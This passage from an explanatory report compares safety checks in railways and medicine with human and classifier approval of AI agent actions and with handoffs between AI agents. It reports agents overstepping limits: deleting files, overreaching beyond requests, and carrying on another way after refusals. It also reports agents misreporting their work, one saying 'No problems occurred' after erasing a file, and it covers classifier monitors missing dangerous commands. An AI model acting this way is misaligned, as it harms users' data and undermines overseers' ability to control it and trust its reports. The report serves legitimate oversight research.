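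Railway interlocking has the same protection. A signaller may clear a signal, then change their mind and return it to red when the train is already too close to stop. If the switches unlocked at once, they could move under the train. *Locking, approach*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, describes a lock that holds the switches in place and keeps conflicting signals at stop for a set time after the signal returns to red. A train travelling at 60 mph and braking at 0.5 metres per second squared takes about 54 seconds to stop, so a 30-second delay would be too short. If the train passes the signal, a second lock takes over. At power-operated switches, the Code requires this lock to take effect by the time the first wheels are 13 feet past the signal.

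Sometimes nobody can keep the condition from changing. A breathing tube can slip when paramedics lift the patient into an ambulance, so they need to keep watching the carbon dioxide trace after confirming that the tube is in place. Runway lights also update continuously. For the valve, repeating the test one minute before loosening the bolts would leave a risk of about 0.12%, which is nearly as good as a lock if the fitter starts on time.

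A test result can also apply only to someone in a particular position. Runway entrance lights go out just before an aircraft reaches the crossing, because a vehicle stopped at the hold line can't get to the runway before the aircraft has passed. A vehicle already moving at the runway's edge can get there in that time, so the lights go out too early for its driver.

### When a check is worth its cost

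Suppose that p is the chance that the precondition is false, d is the chance that the check detects this in time to prevent the loss, and L is the size of the loss. Without the check, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss is p × (1 − d) × L, plus the cost of the check, c. The check pays if

p × d × L > c

If a condition is false once in 10,000 times and acting on it then causes a $1,000,000 loss, a check that catches 90% of these cases is worth up to 0.0001 × 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $90 each time. A check that takes a $60-an-hour worker ten minutes costs $10, so it is easily worth doing, but one that stops a production line for an hour may cost more than it is worth.

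The hardest number to estimate is usually p. If it could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the same check is worth between $9 and $900. A cheap check is worth doing across most of that range, so the exact figure is not worth arguing about. Justifying an expensive one takes better data, such as random inspection results. A long run without accidents is not enough, as the ferry and tablet records showed.

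The formula can also be used to work out how many accidents a system must prevent to justify its cost. Ison gives budgets for the runway lights that average about $33 million a year for 2014 to 2016, and cites an estimate of $1 billion for the liability from one large airliner accident. At those figures, the lights would cover their cost by preventing one such accident every 30 years. Eggert and colleagues put significant runway collisions in the United States at about one every two years, so the lights would need to prevent one in 15. But many of these collisions involve small aircraft or airports without the lights, and cost far less than $1 billion, so the true break-even point is higher. It could still be well below the 52% reduction that the FAA reported for all incursions.

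### False alarms, blind spots and haste

False alarms add to the cost. If a check wrongly stops 2% of safe jobs and each stop costs $1,000, false alarms cost about $20 per check and reduce its value from $90 to $70. If each stop costs $5,000, they cost about $100 per check, and the check isn't worth doing even if it costs nothing else. False alarms also make people less willing to stop. If workers ignore half the genuine warnings, d falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and the check is worth only $45 before subtracting the cost of false alarms.

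An earlier version of the runway lights, tested in Boston in the early 1990s, never went into service because it gave too many false alerts. Its radar merged separate targets and picked up misleading reflections. Better surveillance solved much of the problem. Making the software less sensitive would also have reduced false red lights, but the system would then have missed more aircraft.

A device can also miss the same kind of error every time, just as nurses with the same training can, and repeating the check won't help. Carbon dioxide monitoring, for example, will not show that a breathing tube has gone too far and is supplying only one lung. To detect this, doctors have to listen to both sides of the chest or take an X-ray.

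Sometimes a better sensor can remove the blind spot. The FAA recommended transponders for airport emergency vehicles in May 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Communication failures played role in deadly crash at LaGuardia, NTSB says*, but LaGuardia's fire trucks still had none when the collision happened. Fortune (2026) later reported on the addition of trackers.

A good device can also lead people to abandon another check. With the same one-in-10,000 risk and $1,000,000 loss, the expected loss is $20 per job if looking catches 80% of the dangerous cases. Adding a device that independently catches 90% cuts this to $2 if people keep looking, but only to $10 if they stop. If looking catches 95%, the expected loss without the device is $5, and replacing looking with the device doubles it to $10. Anyone introducing a device therefore needs to measure what people do afterwards as well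 as how often the device is right.

In an emergency, the delay may be the most harmful part of a check. Suppose a check takes 20 seconds and that waiting raises a patient's chance of dying by 0.1 percentage points. If the error it looks for would be fatal, both risks are risks of death and can be compared directly. A check that catches 90% of errors is then worth the delay only if the chance of an error is above about 1 in 900. But people make more mistakes when they hurry, so an emergency can make the check more useful as well as making the delay more dangerous.

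The best checks for emergencies hardly delay the work. Paramedics, for example, can keep ventilating a patient while they watch the carbon dioxide trace. Where a check causes a delay, staff may need a way to override it. Hospitals can limit the override to one drug for one patient, so that the scanner checks the next dose as usual.

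## People approving the actions of AI agents

Unlike a barcode scanner, which reads the code on the drug, a permission prompt gathers no evidence. It only pauses an AI agent until somebody clicks, so that person has to do any checking of the facts. Prompts can also be very frequent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company's programming agent, Claude Code, by default asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

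### From proposal to click

Suppose someone asks an agent to free up space on a laptop by tidying a folder of holiday photos. The job might go like this:

1. The agent writes a short program called tidy.py and proposes the command "python3 tidy.py".
2. The software that runs the agent's commands finds that this one needs approval, and displays it with buttons to allow or refuse it.
3. The user sees an ordinary command with a file name that fits the request, and clicks "allow".
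4. The software runs the program, which can change any file that the user can change.

The program, tidy.py, sorts the photos by year and saves a smaller version of each over the original, which frees up space. The prompt would have looked the same if the program had only counted the photos, so reading the prompt carefully could not have revealed that the originals would be overwritten. Reading tidy.py would have revealed this, and checking the backup drive would have shown whether other copies existed. Only the user knows whether smaller photos are acceptable.

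Approving an action can also cover more than the action on the screen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, for replacing a word in one file. One option was to approve the edit and stop being asked about "sed -i", a command that edits files in place. A user who chose it to save time would have approved later edits to other files too.

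### 290 reports of agents mishandling files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, such as an agent wiping a drive, and the rest described security weaknesses or demonstrated attacks.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 reports (36%). In 80 of them the agent was acting on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information; six reports were in both groups. So in most of these cases nobody had read a prompt. But Zhong and colleagues argue that uninformative prompts are one reason people turn prompts off. One user of Cursor, another programming agent, disabled its delete protection so that it could remove duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project.

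These figures don't measure how often approval fails, because they include only problems that somebody noticed and published. They leave out the times a person read a prompt and rightly refused it. Asking the agent afterwards whether anything went wrong is a poor check. Where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and one said "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

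### Approving actions that nobody asked for

People can answer a prompt carelessly even when it describes the action clearly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The day's goals required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

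Some participants decided whether to approve every action. For others, a language model approved eight actions and referred ten to them, including all seven that went too far. The rest first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

| How permission worked | Participants | Prompts for excessive actions that people approved | Excessive actions carried out, with or without a prompt |
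|---|---|---|---|
| Person decided every action | 34 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| Model reviewed actions first | 44 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| Person wrote rules in advance | 35 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was reasonable even if nobody had requested it. Excluding that call lowers the approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61%, but their order stays the same.

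People who wrote rules mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Their high approval rate partly reflects selection, because anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it and so couldn't refuse any. Selection can't explain most of the gap, since 60.4% of all the excessive actions still went ahead. People's approvals also didn't always match the preferences they had stated before the simulated day, when they were asked whether they would want an assistant to take particular actions. When prompts later came up for actions they had said it should never take, those with rules approved 24 of 56.

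Yan assigned the first participants at random, then recruited more people only for the group that wrote rules. The result doesn't depend on these late additions. Among the 94 participants from the random phase, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided on every action, compared with 20 points in the full sample. But the money and messages were imaginary, and people might have been more careful with their own.

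### How programmers answer prompts

Programmers should be better at judging an agent's commands, but they also see far more of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 others. Of the 107 respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the real figures are probably worse. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent to save time.

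About 77% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is sensible if they can tell from the prompt which requests those are, but they can't tell from "python3 tidy.py" whether the script will do any of these things.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the approval rate as 93%. Anthropic takes such high rates as a sign that many people click by reflex. That may be true, but a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. People may reject plans more often because there are more reasons to dislike a plan than a single command.

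Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do programming work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

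The testers weren't working on their own code, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. The decline within sessions could also be partly a selection effect, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Even so, 13.6% is far below the 60% of excessive actions that people stopped in Yan's study when they made every decision themselves. Yan's prompts used plain language, and seven of the 18 requests should have been refused. The testers had to notice one bad command among many ordinary ones, which is much closer to normal use.

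People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by about 750 sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while experienced users did so in about 9%.

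Resilient Cyber calls this a deliberate shift from approving steps in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* instead stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The figures fit both readings because they don't show how many of the interruptions prevented damage. People who were unhappy with the agent had also probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. Interrupting only works if someone is watching and can react in time. That may be enough when an agent is rewriting a paragraph badly, but a program can overwrite a folder of photos before anyone can stop it.

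### A reviewer with limited capacity

If attention declines with each prompt, asking about harmless actions makes people worse at stopping dangerous ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, put this into a mathematical model. The chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action at the nth prompt is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where C is the number of prompts the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th prompt, half of the dangerous actions by the 50th, and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

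If an agent proposes 100 actions and every tenth one is dangerous, a reviewer who sees them all will catch about 5.2 of the ten dangerous ones, because several arrive after the reviewer's attention has collapsed. If a filter first cuts the list to 30 actions, including nine of the dangerous ones spread evenly, the reviewer will catch about 8.9. One dangerous action goes through unseen, but the reviewer catches more overall because the others arrive earlier. A filter that passes on only five of the ten dangerous actions is slightly worse than no filter, since the reviewer will catch about 4.9.

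Turan ran the model on 125 proposed actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge, using software that scored each one for risk:

| Prompts before tiring (C) | Best share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

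These results come from modelling, and no human reviewed the 125 actions. Turan acknowledges that the benefit of asking reviewers less often follows from the assumption that they tire. The 20% floor and the rate of decline are also guesses.

As in the model, Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. But the reviewer in the model catches every dangerous command at first, while the testers caught only about 17% near the start. If that is typical, giving people fewer prompts of the same kind would raise the catch rate to about 17% at best. Catching more would also require prompts that are easier to judge.

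### Asking less, showing more and allowing undo

Designers have several ways to improve on a stream of bare commands:

| Remedy | What it checks | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only for consequential actions | Whether the action matches a rule | That the rules recognise every consequential action |
| Prompts that show effects | The expected result, which the user compares with the original instructions | That the software has traced every effect and the user reads the summary |
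| Reversible actions | The changes that actually happened | That the user looks before accepting them, and that no effect is beyond undoing |
| Approval by a classifier | Whether the action looks dangerous and fits the user's request | Facts that the classifier can't see, and its reading of what the user meant |

Prompting only for consequential actions requires recognising them, which is difficult from the text of a command. A rule that stops "rm", the usual command for deleting files, won't stop a Python program that deletes them another way. Users' own rules can also be very broad. Anthropic found that about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and that many of these rules in effect allowed any program written in a language such as Python. Someone with such a rule would never see the prompt for tidy.py.

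An approval request that shows an action's effects gives the person something to judge. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies individual invoices into a file called report.csv, and several steps later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can spot the problem only by learning what went into the file.

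Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
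| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information was clearly associated with fewer unsafe approvals. The extra benefit of the summary is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The summary also has to be accurate, and when Hossain and colleagues tested the software that traces the consequences, it detected 89% of violations. Users get no warning about the rest.

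Detailed prompts take about twice as long to answer as a short description. At 100 prompts a day, the most informative version would take a person 55 minutes instead of 27. Participants also refused about 14% of legitimate requests, perhaps because half of the requests they saw were unsafe. If they were equally suspicious when only 1% of requests were unsafe, 1,000 prompts would lead to about eight correct refusals and 141 needless ones. In practice, people would probably become less suspicious, so they would refuse fewer legitimate requests and miss more unsafe ones. Detailed prompts are therefore best for the few actions worth half a minute of thought.

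When an agent's actions are reversible, the user can decide whether to approve them later, with better evidence. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can't accept them itself. In the holiday photos example, the user would see every picture listed as modified while the originals were still intact. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could see what their commands had changed noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, they left the changes for the user to accept or reject. A busy user might miss those three in a long list.

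Undoing a file change can't recall an email or make the agent forget a password it has read, so YoloFS still requires the user's approval before an agent opens sensitive files. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action is reversible and how to recover from it, with stronger warnings for permanent actions. This would help people choose which requests to read carefully, provided the software has good grounds for calling an action reversible, such as having checked that a backup exists.

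### Letting a classifier approve

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, which is a second language model. Anthropic introduced the mode in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no approval. The classifier checks other actions, including most shell commands. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it assesses the same evidence again with more reasoning.

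The launch version received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into approving something. This is similar to an independent check by a second nurse, but the missing output limits what the classifier can verify. If an agent tries to delete a folder because a backup exists, the classifier can recognise that deletion is dangerous and check whether the user requested it. But it can't see the result of any search for the backup, so it can't verify that the files are safe elsewhere.

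Anthropic has since added some direct checks. When a command could discard unsaved work in Git, a system for tracking versions of code, the classifier now receives the project's current status. It also receives information on whether an upload's destination is public or private. It therefore has evidence about whether the precondition holds, in addition to the command's wording.

In the study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89.0%) and missed 116. The testers refused only six of those 116, so adding approval prompts to auto mode would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. If the testers had been as good at spotting the commands auto mode missed as they were at spotting dangerous commands in general, they would have refused about 16.

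The launch version did worse on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond the user's request, and the classifier let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. The second look had cut these false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the misses from 6.6% to 17%.

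In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. The user might have approved something similar earlier, or asked the agent to "clean up" without mentioning deletion. Anthropic says the classifier finds "approval-shaped evidence" and stops without checking further. People make the same mistake when they treat a signature for one job as permission for another.

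Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for was also less common in auto mode. It appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manually approved ones. This is weaker evidence than the tester study, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation of its security. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, but this would add little unless they did so much more carefully than its testers did.

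### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will require human oversight of what the AI Act calls high-risk systems. An agent doesn't fall under these rules merely because it asks for permission. European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

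- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it and bring it to a safe stop.

A bare "approve" button would not meet the requirements of Article 14 if the person couldn't tell what they were approving. But the article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or require anyone to measure how many they do catch. A company could provide good information and training and still have reviewers who approve nearly everything.

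The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a person in a crowd by their face. Nobody using such a system may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. "Separately" suggests that each person should examine the match for themselves, but the article doesn't specify whether the second may know the first one's answer. Two people looking at the same blurred image could also make the same mistake, as two nurses can when they read the same label.

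The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, now apply from 2 December 2027, as AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* confirms. The rules for high-risk AI built into other products apply from 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*.

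### Does approval protect people or assign blame?

When an agent deletes the wrong files, the log may show that a person clicked "allow". The company that made the agent can then point to the user's decision, even if the prompt showed only "python3 tidy.py". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that users now bear almost all the burden of oversight but have hardly any of the tools they need to do it well. The paper also warns that people who rely on automation gradually lose the skills to supervise it. Much of its evidence for this loss of skills comes from other kinds of automation, so it is less certain how fast it happens with AI agents.

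Most of Anthropic's testers (910 people, or 86%) approved a dangerous command. If it had caused real damage, each of them would have been on record as approving it. But when so many people make the same mistake, blaming them individually won't prevent the next one, and the person who designed the approval prompt has a better chance of preventing it.

The case for approval as a safeguard is that even inattentive people stop some harmful actions. Participants in Yan's study who made every decision themselves blocked about 60% of the actions that nobody had asked for, all of which would have gone ahead without a prompt or another control. Some decisions may also depend on facts that only the person can supply, such as whether they want travel insurance or would mind smaller photos. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international consensus report on AI safety research, include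 human oversight among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The others include giving agents as little access as possible and making them easy to interrupt, so oversight is not the only safeguard.

Responsibility can also be useful, because a person who must answer for a decision has a reason to check it, and a manager who must answer for it has a reason to give that person enough time. This only works if checking could change the outcome. One programmer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The programmer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

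Human approval is a much better safeguard when an agent asks in plain words to buy $12 insurance than when it asks to run the fortieth shell command of the afternoon. Employers can test whether reviewers check what they approve by planting harmless requests that a careful reviewer should refuse, much as airports test baggage screeners. If most reviewers approve these requests, the employer should change the approval prompts or block such actions automatically before holding anyone responsible for approving them.

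## Handoffs and approvals between AI agents

When several AI agents share a job, they mostly accept and approve each other's work without a person in between. One agent reads the rules, another writes a plan, and a third carries it out, and each usually works from what the previous one wrote rather than from the original documents. An agent's "done" or "approved" can therefore be wrong in much the same ways as a person's.

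### How a restore test drops out of a plan

Suppose a company asks a group of agents to delete old customer records from a database by Friday. Its policy allows this only after someone has restored the archive copy to a spare machine and found the records intact. Nobody has done that yet. The job might go like this:

1. A reviewing agent reads the policy and correctly reports that deletion must wait for a restore test, that the data team can run one, and that the records can be made read-only in the meantime.
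2. A second agent shortens this to "Archive planned, restore test outstanding." The note still mentions the test, but not that deletion has to wait for it.
3. A planning agent schedules the archive for Wednesday, the deletion for Thursday and the restore test for the following week. The precondition has become a later task.
4. Another agent runs the copying program, which skips a table that some other program has locked. It finishes without an error message, and the agent reports "archive done".
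5. The agent with access to the database sees an approved plan and a finished archive, and deletes the records.

Searching the notes for "restore test" would suggest that nothing had gone missing. "Archive done" is true in the narrow sense that the program finished. *MAESTRO* (2026), which describes a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that faulty runs often end without any hard error signal, so the absence of an error is weak evidence of success. Later agents can also add confidence without adding evidence. In an example from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a chain of agents settled on a confident probability, though the later agents had not checked whether the earlier ones had found anything substantial.

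### Turning a requirement into a caveat

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial office tasks to measure how often this happens. In one task, an agent is supposed to send a redacted summary about a supplier before a deadline. Company policy requires a security review first, and the approval is missing.

A reviewing model saw the full record and identified the problem. A model then wrote a handoff, and a separate model call, the executor, chose an action. The executor saw the handoff, the goal and some notes, but not the policy or the approval record. In all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, the reviewer had correctly found the problem and nobody granted the missing approval along the way. So if the handoff no longer treated the approval as a requirement, it could not be because the reviewer had missed the problem or the facts had changed.

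In the control runs, the handoff passed on the blocking condition directly. It stated that the action must stop, what had to happen first, who could approve it, and what to do in the meantime. The other handoffs changed the condition in one of five ways. Several of these had more than one version, and the table gives the version that weakened the condition most often:

| Kind of handoff | What tended to happen to the condition | Condition weakened or lost | Executor requested the forbidden action |
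|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly (control) | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Summarised several times | Details disappeared, or a stop became a caveat | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Approval left to the next agent | A named duty became an optional check | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated agreement that the risk was low | The objection merged into an apparent consensus | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | A stop became a change to ongoing work | 65.3% | 29.2% |
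| Compared with a similar past case | An old approval replaced the current one | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Summarising damaged more handoffs than leaving the approval to the next agent, but led to about half as many forbidden requests. This may be because the executor is unsure what to do when a summary lacks detail, but is more likely to go ahead when a note leaves the decision to it. The format also mattered. When the summariser had to keep a fixed set of fields, it weakened the condition in 27.8% of runs, and the executor never requested the forbidden action.

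The rates of forbidden requests partly reflect the experimenters' instruction that the executor treat the handoff as authoritative and carry on if it contained only caveats. An executor told to stop at every caveat would have requested fewer forbidden actions, but would also have stopped at harmless caveats. The rates also varied widely by model. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never requested a forbidden action, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro with reasoning switched on did so in 58.3% of runs.

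Sun and colleagues then took 64 unrepaired handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and ran each through two executors, with and without various remedies:

| Remedy | Executor recognised the block | Executor requested the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| Restore the full condition | 99.2% | 0% |
| Restore everything except the label marking it as a stop | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Leave the handoff alone, but tell the executor to check authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |
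| Leave the handoff alone, but supply the result of a permission lookup | 82.8% | 0% |

Checking permission just before acting works well for that action, and it is the closest thing in the table to verification. But the handoff note still omits a condition, so another agent that later plans from it without making the check will also plan without that condition.

The direct handoff made no errors in any of the 336 control runs, which is good evidence that the condition need not get lost. But it would also pass on a reviewer's mistaken report that the approval had arrived, just as an accurate read-back repeats a controller's wrong altitude. The tasks were also simple, with fixed permissions and a short list of possible actions, so the percentages may not carry over to real offices.

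*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Li and Wang in which the loss of facts about company policy rose from 0% when one agent did the whole job to 85% when a coordinating agent delegated parts of it. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found that models reviewing proposed actions often approve more of the risky ones when a handoff omits that a claim was unverified.

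### Missing checks and mistaken ones

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to catalogue such failures. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorted 1,642 records of agents at work, from seven software frameworks, into 14 kinds of failure. Poor system design accounted for 44.2% of failures, misunderstandings between agents for 32.3%, and missing or wrong verification for 23.5%. The models are now old, so these shares are mainly of historical interest. They also understate how much checking could help, since a good final check can catch a mistake that began as a misunderstanding.

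*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to newer agents. With Gemini 3 Flash, 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful runs contained an incorrect verification, where the agent checked something and wrongly passed it. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 94% and 50%. Some of this gap is true by definition, because anyone who knows that an answer is wrong will also call the check that passed it wrong. More surprisingly, half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs included a faulty check, so a good result did not mean that the checking had worked.

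*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a later paper, includes "detection without consequence" in its list of failures. This fits Sun's office tasks, where the reviewer found the problem and the executor often went ahead anyway.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models alone would not fix these failures. They thought that even capable individuals can fail badly in a poorly organised group.

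### Eight modules and nobody testing the whole

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Aligning AI Teams* with five of Anthropic's Claude models. They gave the same programming job either to one agent or to a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided the job into eight modules and handed one to each coder.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so the budget allowed at most 14 treatments among the 100 test patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The agents couldn't meet both goals, and the experiment tested whether a team would choose between them differently from a single agent.

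With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less for two weaker models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model on its own therefore gives little idea of how a team of copies will behave.

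Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the same tendency that made students slower to help when others could hear the seizure. A coder who finished a module often never ran the complete program. Coders who noticed that it missed patients were more likely than an agent working alone to leave the problem to someone else or explain it away. Staying within an assigned task is usually sensible, since an agent that rewrites everyone else's work can also do harm. But if all eight coders stay within their modules, nobody takes responsibility for the patients the program misses.

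The evidence for this explanation is strong for the sepsis job and weaker for the news job. For sepsis, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models. The difference shrank to 4 points after allowing for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, so these behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap. However, another Claude model identified the behaviours from the transcripts already knowing each run's final result, which could have biased its reading. In the news job, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

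Reviews didn't reliably help. In some teams, a reviewer had to approve each module before its coder could finish it, and some of these reviewers were also told to consider the safety of the whole system. It worked better to make one coder the *safety lead*, responsible for testing the complete program and allowed to change any file, or to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. In the sepsis job, having a safety lead raised the average score by 26 points, and writing down the requirements raised it by 15. Doing both raised it by 32, enough to match a single agent.

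The two measures seem to work differently. The lead made it more likely that somebody would test the whole program and fix it, while the document hardly affected testing but made the agents choose more cautiously. The lead's check fits the end-to-end argument of Saltzer and colleagues because it is applied to the decisions about patients rather than to the modules that feed into them. Even together, the measures only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 in the news job, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment with another company's models.

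### Comparing a handoff with a contract

A safety lead is a language model and can overlook things. Ordinary software can check some handoffs instead. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a commercial system that compares each message between agents with a written contract and with values from earlier messages. The contract contains facts such as price limits, approved suppliers and required fields. If the contract permits a 10% discount and a pricing agent passes on 40%, the software stops the message before another agent can issue the invoice. In an insurance example, it stopped a payout of €1,310 where the contract allowed €810.

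Elina tested the system by planting errors in six simulated workflows, including hospital triage and online sales. The first version of the paper reported better results in all six. A later audit found that some of the scoring programs had counted any early stop as a successful check, even when there was no error to catch.

Elina then read through all 94 stops by hand. Of these, 45 caught a planted error, 13 caught a real one, and one was a reasonable request for help. The other 35 (37%) were false alarms, including 17 of the 22 stops in hospital triage. Many came from settings left over from earlier trials, which made the software too strict. Eight came from treating a legitimately empty answer, such as no known allergies, as missing information.

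Excluding false alarms, the checks improved scores by 8% to 29% in five workflows and made almost no difference in the sixth, software development. When false alarms counted as failed work, the checked workflows did worse than the unchecked ones in four of the six. Elina has since fixed the faults and replayed the saved outputs, but has not yet reported a new live trial. All the tests used one model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

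The software accepts a false statement if the statement breaks no rule in the contract. In the database example, the contract could require a field called "restore test" to contain "passed" before anyone deletes records. That would stop the plan that put the test after the deletion, but an agent could still write "passed" without running the test unless the value came straight from the testing system. If the contract itself is wrong, the software will make the same mistake every time.

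### Writing the test before the work starts

Many jobs have no standing contract, so someone has to decide what a good result looks like for each one. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system in which the planning agent does this while dividing up the task. For each step, the planner writes tests as short Python programs or as written questions for a reviewing model. VeriMAP checks the step's output against these tests. If a test fails, the agent doing the step tries again, up to three times by default. If the output still fails, the planner writes a new plan.

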